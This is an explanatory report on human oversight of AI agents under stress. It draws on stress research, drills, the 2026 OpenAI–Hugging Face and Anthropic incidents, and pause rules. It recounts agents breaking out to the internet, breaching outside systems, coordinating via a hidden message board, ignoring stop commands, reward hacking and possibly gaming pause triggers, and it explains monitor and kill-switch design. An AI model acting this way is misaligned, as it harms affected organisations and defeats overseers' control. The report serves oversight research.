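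In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors of judgement, described two conditions for trusting such intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Firefighting often meets both conditions, because the physics of fire doesn't change from year to year and the commander soon sees whether the water is working.

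Overseeing AI may meet neither condition. A new version of a model can behave differently from the one an engineer learned on, and feedback is often poor. An overseer who dismisses an alert and hears nothing more will probably remember it as a correct decision, even if the agent did harm that nobody found. Years of experience could then make the overseer more confident but no more accurate.

Experience can still help engineers notice problems. An engineer who knows how an agent normally behaves may spot unusual behaviour long before anyone can explain it. The engineer should then limit what the agent can do while someone investigates.

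### Training for stress and surprise

Nuclear researchers have proposed training people so that stress disrupts their work less. *The effects of stress on nuclear power plant operational decision making*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends practising mental skills until they need less attention and memory, and training crews to keep communicating under stress. Its companion report, *Cognitive skill training for nuclear power plant operational decision making*, identifies 19 approaches to training people for severe accidents. These proposals are sensible, but they aren't evidence that the training works.

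The best-studied method is stress inoculation training, which began as a treatment for anxiety. Trainees learn what stress does to them and practise ways of coping, such as controlled breathing or replacing alarming thoughts with useful ones. They then use those skills under increasing pressure. In 1996 Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of the training, with 1,837 participants. It reduced anxiety and improved performance, and its correlation with performance was about 0.3. If half the participants were trained, that correlation means a randomly chosen trained person would outperform a randomly chosen untrained one about two times in three.

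That is a substantial benefit, and larger than the average harm that stress did to working memory in the meta-analysis by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and participants were different. Many participants in the training studies were students anxious about exams or public speaking. The results are therefore more encouraging for fear of blame than for fear of an event, and they don't show whether calmer people are better at working out why an agent has copied a password.

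Practising for surprise may matter more. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots in a simulator of an aircraft that most of them hardly knew. All the pilots practised handling the same faults, but the practice was predictable for ten of them and varied and unpredictable for the other ten. They then all faced a surprise fault that required them to apply what they had learned.

The pilots whose practice was unpredictable took longer to identify faults during training, but they understood and handled the surprise better. A company that judged its drills by how smoothly they went would have chosen the wrong programme. The sample was small, at twenty pilots, and the surprise drew on principles they had just practised. A completely new kind of AI behaviour would be harder to handle. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rehearse the same incident every quarter.

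### A ten-minute routine

Companies would prefer training that is quicker than a course. In the resuscitation experiment, Hunziker and colleagues randomly chose half of the students to receive ten minutes of extra instruction. These students learned that feeling overwhelmed can make people lose track of what to do, and that when this happens they should ask aloud, "What is the patient's condition?" and "What immediate action is needed?" The other 62 students received no extra instruction.

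| | Instructed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Average stress across four points in the session (scale of 1 to 20) | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| Stress during the resuscitation itself | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| Seconds of compressions and shocks in the first 120 | 57.8 | 52.2 |
| Seconds before starting treatment | 42.0 | 43.3 |

The instructed students reported slightly less stress on average, a statistically significant difference that came from the periods before and after the resuscitation. During the resuscitation, their stress was no lower than the other group's. Having a plan most likely helped by making the students a little less nervous beforehand.

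They also spent 5.5 seconds longer treating the patient, about 10% more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from 3.1 seconds less to 14.2 seconds more, so the routine could have been slightly harmful, useless or quite helpful. Hunziker and colleagues chose the number of students to detect a change in stress, so the study could have missed a useful change in performance. A quarter of the instructed students never asked the questions aloud, but excluding them didn't change the result much.

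None of the students had learned resuscitation in their medical course before the study, although they had a practice session on the simulator. Asking what to do next can't help much if you don't know the answer. An experienced engineer might gain more from a similar pair of questions, such as "What can the agent reach now?" and "What would cut it off?", but nobody has tested this.

Longer training doesn't guarantee better performance either. Hunziker and colleagues describe a German trial in which intensive-care staff took a teamwork course that included some psychology. The course was no better than traditional training at reducing the stress response or improving medical performance, though it did not focus specifically on stress.

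### Drills for AI incidents

Some organisations already rehearse AI incidents. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with technology companies and other agencies, and it held a second one that September. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident and say what they would do. The two exercises led to a January 2025 guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, but they did not produce figures on how often participants misread the situation or stopped a system needlessly.

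No published drill seems to have measured whether overseers make better decisions about stopping an AI system after training. Tabletop exercises can still reveal practical problems, such as nobody knowing who is authorized to shut a system down, or the only person with the password being on holiday. But saying in a meeting that you would stop a run is much easier than stopping a real one at three in the morning.

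To measure performance, a drill needs a working simulation in which overseers see realistic logs and can stop the agent. Some of the alerts should be false alarms. Otherwise, an overseer who stops every run will get a perfect score, and people will learn to do that in drills but not in real life. The organisers should record when each overseer noticed the problem, what they thought was happening and when they acted, because a pass or fail grade won't show which of these went wrong. They should also include some incidents that nobody has rehearsed.

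Measuring whether training helps takes more people than most companies have on call. Suppose that untrained overseers miss 40% of real incidents and that training cuts this to 20%. A study that tested each person once would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A company with ten on-call engineers could test them repeatedly, but they would get better with practice and start to expect an incident. Several companies would probably have to use the same scenarios and pool their results.

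It is also hard to decide how much drills should frighten people. Drills without pressure don't show whether skills hold up under stress, but an overseer who fears a bad mark may learn to hide uncertainty, or to avoid stopping a run until the evidence is beyond dispute. Desaulniers's findings suggest at least keeping the rules stable and the grading consistent. It would also help not to mark overseers down for a needless stop that was reasonable on the evidence available, because those who lose marks for it in a drill will expect to be blamed for it in a real incident.

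## How have people responded in AI incidents so far?

Drills can record what each overseer noticed, believed and did, but for real incidents the public relies mostly on what companies publish, which is far more about their agents than about their staff. The fullest account covers the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym used previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's store of software packages to reach the internet, then used leaked credentials to break into Hugging Face.

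OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this and did too little at most of them. In its technical report, OpenAI describes what the staff did but gives few of their reasons and doesn't say whether anyone felt stressed or afraid.

### The warnings in May and June

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the package store as a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say which team, how it interpreted the behaviour or whether it told anyone else. The agents kept using the message board through June.

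The next warning was the alert of 27 June. The responders knew about the message board but not about the agents' administrator credentials, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Two days later, agents began running their own commands on the package store. OpenAI does not say how long the investigation took, whom the on-call staff advised or whether someone else made the final decision.

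With the 2% stopping threshold from the earlier example, even someone 95% sure that the activity was harmless should have stopped the run. But nobody has published what losses the responders were weighing, and they may have thought the worst outcome was a spoiled test.

OpenAI has described this failure in two ways. In its technical report, it says that with hindsight some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it uses "should" instead. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, points out the difference. "Should" suggests that the staff misjudged what they knew at the time, while "could" leaves that open.

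### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package store, and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and software agents had installed to run commands. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI also blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

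The repair was quick, but it dealt with only part of the problem. The break-in had at least two possible explanations. Either the agents had come across one serious flaw, or they would keep looking for ways around any barrier they met and share what they found. The break-in alone couldn't show which explanation was right, because either could have led to it. Fixing the flaw would solve the problem only if the first explanation was right.

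The message board was better evidence for the second explanation, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about it. Rebuilding the package store also wiped the board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. According to the critical commentary, people should also have wondered how many separate agents had learned the same trick.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. Agents that needed time to find another route would also have failed at first, so these failures did not confirm the fix, though anyone watching might have thought they did. A small trial under close observation would have been a better test.

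OpenAI instead restarted on a large scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the ExploitGym experiments of 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC that day. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, whether anyone objected or whether there was a deadline.

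### The intrusion nobody saw

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion of 11 to 13 July while it was happening, so nobody there made any decisions about it. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

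Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's existing monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Because they received no alert, stress can't explain why they didn't respond to one.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had found agents breaking into OpenAI's package store. OpenAI does not say whether anyone considered that its agents might also be behind the Hugging Face attack, and the people who contacted Hugging Face may not have known about the earlier incident.

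*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the answer came by accident on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack.

### The alert of 19 July

That investigation began on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to the package store. This time responders stopped the tests, but the first stops came about five and a half hours after the alert.

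| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen further credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine underlying the package store |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account |

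Stopping the runs within an hour or two might have prevented much of this. But the alert showed only some odd requests, which responders did not link to ExploitGym until later. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, although the on-call staff could have been anywhere. OpenAI does not say when a person first looked at it. Reading it at noon UTC and waiting five hours would be a very different decision from reading it at 5 p.m. UTC and acting within minutes.

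After that, the response grew quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

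OpenAI does not explain why it took five days to stop training the model after learning about the link to Hugging Face. Staff may have been tracking down copies and preserving evidence, or they may have been reluctant to give up the work.

OpenAI later paused some training of other models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. However, OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the July Hugging Face incident, and it had also judged that another model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk. The pause is therefore poor evidence of how much the incident alarmed anyone.

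### Why did people do too little?

The simplest explanation for May and June is that the people who saw the warnings were not alarmed enough. On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test. This may have reassured them, since agents in such a test are supposed to attack things. OpenAI's statement that the wider implications "were not yet understood" in early July also fits this explanation. But it leaves open why people who had seen agents get around their restrictions weren't more worried.

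Familiarity could be the reason. The critical commentary argues that OpenAI expected its models to keep trying to bypass its controls, so one more attempt did not stand out. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, a common problem. The operators at Three Mile Island had similarly grown used to high temperatures beyond a leaking valve. Familiarity could plausibly explain the response to both early warnings, but the argument comes from an outside critic who inferred what staff thought from their actions.

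Too many alerts could also have made people less responsive. The responders investigated the alert of 27 June and traced it to the right source, but a long queue could still have made them keen to close the case. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff were handling.

Unclear ownership is the explanation with the best support in the documents. One team knew about the message board in May and responders knew in June, but the leaders handling the July outage did not. OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings and is now clarifying who may stop or restart a run. It also observes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, so each team may have thought the problem belonged to another. The new rules on stopping and restarting runs are weaker evidence, because a company will fix many things after an embarrassing incident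 that did not cause it. Unclear ownership also can't explain why the people who knew about the agents' behaviour let it continue.

Staff may have been afraid of disrupting research, though OpenAI's account contains no evidence that anyone held back for this reason. OpenAI says that its security work after the incident came at significant cost and delayed frontier research, and an on-call engineer could have expected trouble for interrupting a colleague's experiment. Fear of blame would then have made the engineer want stronger evidence before stopping a run. However, stopping one test run is much less disruptive than stopping the training of a major model.

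Responders may also have been tired or short of colleagues to consult, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and 5 July fell on the Independence Day weekend. But three dates are too few to show a pattern, and OpenAI gives no information about staffing.

The most likely explanation is that staff had become used to strange behaviour and nobody had the job of putting the separate warnings together. Acute stress is also possible, because a frightened person can settle for the first explanation that seems to fit, as Keinan's students did. But nothing suggests that the responders were frightened in June, and the investigation ended with advice to carry on, as we would expect if they saw no emergency.

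### The runaway email agent

Summer Yue reacted much faster in February 2026. Yue had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing without approval. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes the timed screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on and told the agent to describe what it was doing. Yue then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued to issue commands, and in one it had written a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop the agent from the phone and ran to the computer that hosted it.

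Yue went from asking for an explanation to ordering a stop in less than two minutes, with no sign of decision inertia. The question may have taken some of that time, but it probably didn't change the outcome, because the agent ignored the later commands as well. The screenshots do not show when Yue reached the computer or how many emails the agent deleted before then.

The main failure was a lack of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because the agent did not respond to the control that Yue had at hand. Stress could also explain the three commands in a row, since it can make people repeat what normally works, and people usually control a chat agent by typing. But each message took only seconds to send, and the alternative was to leave the phone and run, so trying again was reasonable for a calm person too. The comparison with defusing a bomb, from a humorous post written afterwards,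 suggests that Yue felt real urgency, but it can't show whether stress impaired any decision.

Yue also had an easier decision than OpenAI's responders. The inbox was Yue's own, Yue could see the deletions as they happened, and Yue had almost nothing to lose by stopping the agent. The responders were watching agents whose task was to attack computer systems. They did not know that some agents had administrator access, and stopping the agents would have interrupted other people's work. These differences are enough to explain why Yue acted within minutes and the responders did not, even if Yue was no more afraid than they were.

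### Anthropic's incidents

Nobody at Anthropic had to make an urgent decision while its models were breaking into outside systems, because nobody noticed until long afterwards. The company began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day they found signs that Claude, the company's AI model, might have reached the internet. They identified three break-ins the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two they managed to reach had not noticed anything.

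Anthropic stopped its tests on suspicion, before it had confirmed any break-in, while OpenAI's responders had let a run continue after confirming that agents were misusing the network. Anthropic's staff had just seen another company's agents attack a real organisation, which was a good reason to think their own might have done so too. Fear of blame could also have favoured stopping, since carrying on after OpenAI's announcement would have been hard to defend. The difference therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were better judges.

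Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to step in, but nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. In one run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour.

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic acknowledges two mistakes in its review. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed another set that also involved internet access. Staff came across the missed records in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. They then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe.

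The second mistake was in the diagnosis. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless. It said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

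Anthropic links both mistakes to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. This is a rare case of a company naming pressure as a reason for mistakes in handling an AI incident. However, the pressure was about time and lasted several days, and Anthropic does not mention fear. Speed may have been the right choice, because the affected organisations could not start repairs until somebody told them about the incidents.

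### Precautions during the PHP flaws

In October 2026, some organisations acted before any known harm occurred. Security researchers using AI models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but news of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). This was not strictly an AI incident, because no AI system had caused harm or acted outside its limits.

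By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass attacks. This doesn't show that the restrictions were needless, since attacks may have stayed rare partly because so many sites took precautions. The restrictions were also partial and easy to reverse, so they made sense even if the chance of an attack was low. We don't know how frightened the people who ordered them were, or whether they would have decided differently if calm.

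### Lasting worry among staff

Some people at AI companies now seem to be worried much of the time. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

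This worry is closer to what Robinson and colleagues call anxiety than to acute stress. Experiments that use a five-minute mock interview or a session of electric shocks can't show how months of worry affect an overseer. Prolonged worry might make people quicker to stop a system, or it might tire them until they respond less carefully.

The article doesn't show which, because it is about whether to release models, not how people handle alerts. People who talk to a reporter may also be more worried than their colleagues. But if the mood has changed since the summer, on-call staff may now respond quite differently from those who let the run continue in June.

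### What nobody has recorded

None of these companies has published measurements of how its overseers felt or how clearly they were thinking during an incident. Such measurements would help most alongside ordinary work records, since a decision can have several causes at once.

| Possible explanation | Record that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Too little alarm | Responders' estimates of the danger, written before they knew the outcome |
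| Familiarity | Earlier cases of similar behaviour and what staff did about them |
| Too many alerts | The number of alerts in each shift and the share that were false |
| Unclear ownership | Who received each warning and who could order a stop |
| Fear of disrupting work | Messages about cost or delay, and how managers treated people who had stopped earlier runs |
| Tiredness | Hours on duty and hours of sleep |
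| Acute stress | Stress ratings or heart-rate recordings, compared with the same people's during routine alerts |

Companies probably have some of these records already, in chat logs and shift rotas. OpenAI's investigation process was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents might show why staff made the decisions they did.

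METR may also learn more about Anthropic's incidents, because the company has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with the investigators. But by the time anyone asks people how they felt, their memories will be months old and influenced by what they have learned since.

Published accounts also leave out most needless stops. A company has to explain itself when its agents break into another organisation, but it has little reason to announce that an engineer halted a harmless run. The failures at OpenAI therefore can't show that overseers in general are too slow to act. To find out whether they are, companies would have to log every serious alert, including those that led to needless stops and those that staff correctly dismissed.

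## Should an AI system be paused by default when nobody can decide in time?

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept running for about five and a half hours after an alert before responders began stopping them. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to its most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is a false alarm. Nuclear plants, airlines and stock exchanges have used related rules for decades, partly because people tend to decide badly in the first moments of an emergency.

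### Three ways to stop a system

In the simplest arrangement, the system runs until a person orders it to stop. With a default pause, it stops a set time after an alert unless someone shows that the alert is false. With an automatic trip, it stops without a human decision as soon as a measurement crosses a limit, for example when an agent contacts a forbidden address.

| What a stressed overseer might do | A person must order the stop | Default pause | Automatic trip |
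|---|---|---|---|
| Fail to notice the alert | The system keeps running | It stops when the time runs out | It stops at once |
| Keep deliberating without acting | The system keeps running | It stops when the time runs out | It stops at once |
| Settle too soon on a harmless explanation | The system keeps running | The system keeps running | It stops, but the overseer may restart it too soon |
| Hold back for fear of blame | The system keeps running | It stops, unless the overseer calls the alert false | It stops at once |
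| Stop a harmless system in a panic | Needless stop | Needless stop | Needless stop, if people can also stop it by hand |

A default pause protects well against delay but poorly against premature closure, because an overseer who decides too soon that all is well will cancel the pause. These comparisons rest on reasoning about how each arrangement works, as no published experiment seems to have tested stressed overseers under all three.

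### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI announced its rule on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of activity such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity.

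If OpenAI's monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is a false positive. The monitoring covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by the Astra models.

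The two periods can add up to an hour, which would still be much shorter than the response time in July. If the alert of 19 July had triggered the rule, the deadline for a pause would have been 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read 956 stored secrets. But that alert came from a different monitoring tool and showed only some unusual requests, so it might not have counted as severe enough.

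The rule also has a gap, because the activity continues during the 30 minutes and a person still has to stop it at the end. Someone who is still deliberating at minute 31 can let the run continue, even if the company expects them to stop it. OpenAI is working on a way to terminate evaluations if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. That would help if an engineer slept through the page, but not if three teams answered and then argued for an hour. A timer that paused the run unless somebody cancelled the pause would cover both cases.

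OpenAI seems to be moving towards automatic shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the company's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company also told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing automated shutdown capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

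### What counts as conclusive?

The word "conclusively" means that responders who are unsure should pause, even without proof that anything is wrong. This makes sense when missing a real danger would do far more harm than a needless pause. With the 2% stopping threshold from the earlier example, responders should carry on only if they are at least 98% sure there is no danger. But OpenAI gives no figure, so one responder might take "conclusively" to mean 95% sure and another 99.9%.

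What a stressed responder considers conclusive could depend on what they fear. Someone who fears an attack may never find the evidence conclusive and may pause every time, which is the error the rule tolerates. Someone who dreads stopping a colleague's expensive run has a reason to find a harmless explanation quickly and call it conclusive. The deadline could make this more likely, because time pressure makes people search less. The students in Keinan's study answered too early under threat even without a deadline.

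A rule of pausing by default should make responders less afraid to pause, since they can say they were following it. It may also make them more afraid to let the run continue, because anyone who declares an alert false is vouching that the run is safe. Nobody has measured either effect.

"False positive" is ambiguous too. On 27 June, the monitoring tool correctly detected agents probing the network, and responders correctly traced this to a cybersecurity test. If a false positive means the activity did not happen, the new rule would have required a pause, provided the alert was severe enough. If it means the activity was harmless, the same responders could have made the same mistake. OpenAI could avoid this by listing what responders must establish, such as what the agents can reach and whether anyone approved that access beforehand.

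### Thirty minutes without nuclear operators

Nuclear designers also use a period of 30 minutes, but for the opposite purpose. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers faults that could become dangerous within about half an hour. Safety systems should respond to these automatically and keep the plant safe for roughly 30 minutes without help from operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests the same minimum before operators need to act in the control room, and 60 minutes before they need to act elsewhere on the site.

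Nuclear operators therefore spend the 30 minutes investigating while machines control the danger, whereas at OpenAI the danger may be growing while responders spend their 30 minutes investigating. An AI company that copied the nuclear approach would pause a run as soon as a severe alert came in, before asking people to work out what had happened.

Stress is part of the reason for the nuclear convention. ONR assumes that operators are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they may be under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. However, it acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Research on stress hormones doesn't support 30 minutes either, since cortisol is often near its peak by then. The extra time probably helps mainly by letting people gather information.

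Operators can still act during the 30 minutes. They may start a safety system early or try to fix one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from turning off a working system while the plant still needs it. At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident much worse by cutting back the emergency water. A similar rule for AI would let any responder pause a run, but nobody could cancel an automatic pause while the monitors still detected dangerous activity.

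ONR accepts that some people can respond safely in less than 30 minutes. Its example is a crane driver, who is already concentrating on the load, faces only a few possible faults and should respond to all of them by stopping the crane. Someone overseeing an AI system would be in much the same position if they had a reliable stop button and instructions to press it at every severe alert. The job is harder if they have to judge whether the alert is real.

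We can't easily measure how well the convention works, because serious reactor accidents are rare and plants differ in many other ways. ONR notes that time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one. The convention also applies only to accidents that designers have planned for, and an AI system may behave in a way that nobody planned for.

### The take-off decision speed

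Pilots have seconds to decide whether to abandon a take-off, so airlines settle most of the question beforehand. Before each take-off, the crew works out V1, the highest speed at which they can normally still stop on the runway. Beyond it, they should continue unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, many airlines tell pilots to stop for any fault at low speed, but as V1 approaches, crews usually stop only for major problems such as an engine fire. Most modern aircraft also suppress some warnings at high speed during take-off, so that a minor fault doesn't prompt a dangerous stop.

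A fixed speed helps because even a short delay matters. An aircraft typically gains 3 to 6 knots every second, so three seconds of thought can add 9 to 18 knots. In a 1970 Qantas simulator study, 17% of pilots' reactions came more than four seconds after the first call about an engine failure.

Some pilots still stop too late. *Takeoff Safety*, a presentation from the International Civil Aviation Organization, reports that about 2% of abandoned take-offs happen above 120 knots, but that these account for most of the accidents in which aircraft overrun the runway. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, analysed 135 accidents and serious incidents in which pilots began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway.

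| Was it right to stop after V1? | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| No, the pilots should have continued | 51% | 44% |
| Yes | 33% | 32% |
| Unknown | 16% | 24% |

The industry introduced new training material in 1993. The rate of these accidents and incidents then fell by about 25%, but van Es found no clear proof that the training was responsible, since engines and tyres may also have become more reliable. The table can't show how often pilots break the rule, because it leaves out flights on which they followed it and had no accident. It does show that a rule doesn't always prevent a bad decision when something alarming happens. During one take-off from Frankfurt, a captain heard a loud bang, felt severe vibration and concluded that the aircraft was unsafe to fly. A tyre had burst, and in this case the aircraft stopped safely.

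Pilots should stop after V1 only if the aircraft is unsafe to fly, and Van Es found that they have difficulty recognising when it is. But removing this exception would have made things worse for the third of crews who were right to stop. OPSGROUP's *Go no go why are we rejecting above V1* cites a 2017 accident in which the crew of an MD-83 airliner correctly stopped after V1. The aircraft could not have flown because the control surface that raises its nose had jammed.

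V1 also shows that stopping isn't always the safe choice. If an AI agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, stopping it could leave doctors unable to read them. Engineers could decide beforehand which steps are safe to interrupt and which the agent should finish before pausing.

### Trading halts

US stock exchanges automatically halt trading to interrupt frightened traders. They suspend it for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After a 15-minute halt, the exchanges reopen with auctions, so nobody has to judge whether traders have calmed down.

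The first trigger halted trading four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread, including one second after the market opened on 16 March. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), exchange representatives, working with advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. However, the exchanges were assessing their own rules, and the index still ended 16 March down 12%.

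Independent evidence on these trading halts, known as circuit breakers, is more mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile right after the market reopened, but that the halts increased trading and especially supported purchases of the worst-hit shares. MIT Sloan describes a mathematical model by Chen and colleagues in which the mere existence of a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices.

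Critics also worry about a "magnet effect", which the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy describes as traders rushing to sell before an expected halt. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found the opposite in 2020, when traders tended to hold back just before the halts. An AI company might face a different version of the problem, because an agent that learned what triggers a pause could keep its activity just below the limit.

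The exchanges also test the halts four times a year, and firms can practise taking part in the reopening auctions. AI companies could rehearse pauses and restarts in the same way, which would show whether the stop button works before anyone needs it.

### What pauses cost

Pausing by default will stop many harmless runs, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many alerts are real. Suppose a company gets 1,000 severe alerts, and each minute of a real breach does as much harm as one needless stop. These figures and those that follow are invented.

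Suppose that when a person must order the stop, they take three hours to stop a real breach and never stop a harmless run, and that when the system pauses by default after 30 minutes, responders clear 80% of false alarms before the pause. An automatic trip immediately stops any run that triggers an alert. A fourth arrangement, closer to nuclear practice, immediately pauses any such run but lets responders resume it once they have cleared the alert. Suppose a pause they lift within half an hour does a quarter as much harm as a full needless stop.

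| Arrangement | Total harm if 5% of alerts are real | Total harm if 1% are real |
|---|---|---|
| A person must order the stop | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Default pause after 30 minutes | 1,690 | 498 |
| Automatic trip | 950 | 990 |
| Immediate pause that responders can lift | 380 | 396 |

An automatic trip does less harm than a default pause if more than about 2.6% of alerts are real. Below that, the default pause does less harm because responders can clear false alarms first. Pausing immediately does the least harm in both columns, but only because a short pause does little harm here. If a short pause did as much harm as a full stop, pausing immediately would be no better than the trip.

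The table's figures also hold only if responders never mistake a real breach for a false alarm. If they cleared one breach in ten by mistake, and each continued for a day, the harm figure for the default pause in the first column would rise from 1,690 to about 8,700. The evidence responders accept as conclusive could therefore matter more than whether they have 20 minutes or 40.

Safety measures already use substantial computing power and delay work at AI companies. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. In August, many Astra tests and training runs were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

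If a system stops too often, people may disable the automatic stop. The Deepwater Horizon's chief electronics technician testified that the crew had set the general alarm so that it would not sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms waking people at night. The US exchanges' working group likewise rejected a lower first trigger of 5% for trading halts, citing earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

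Measures milder than a full pause can make a false alarm less harmful. A bill in the US Congress would let regulators slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on the threat, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from the Office of Rep. Lieu. The software company Salesforce already sells a tool that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account.

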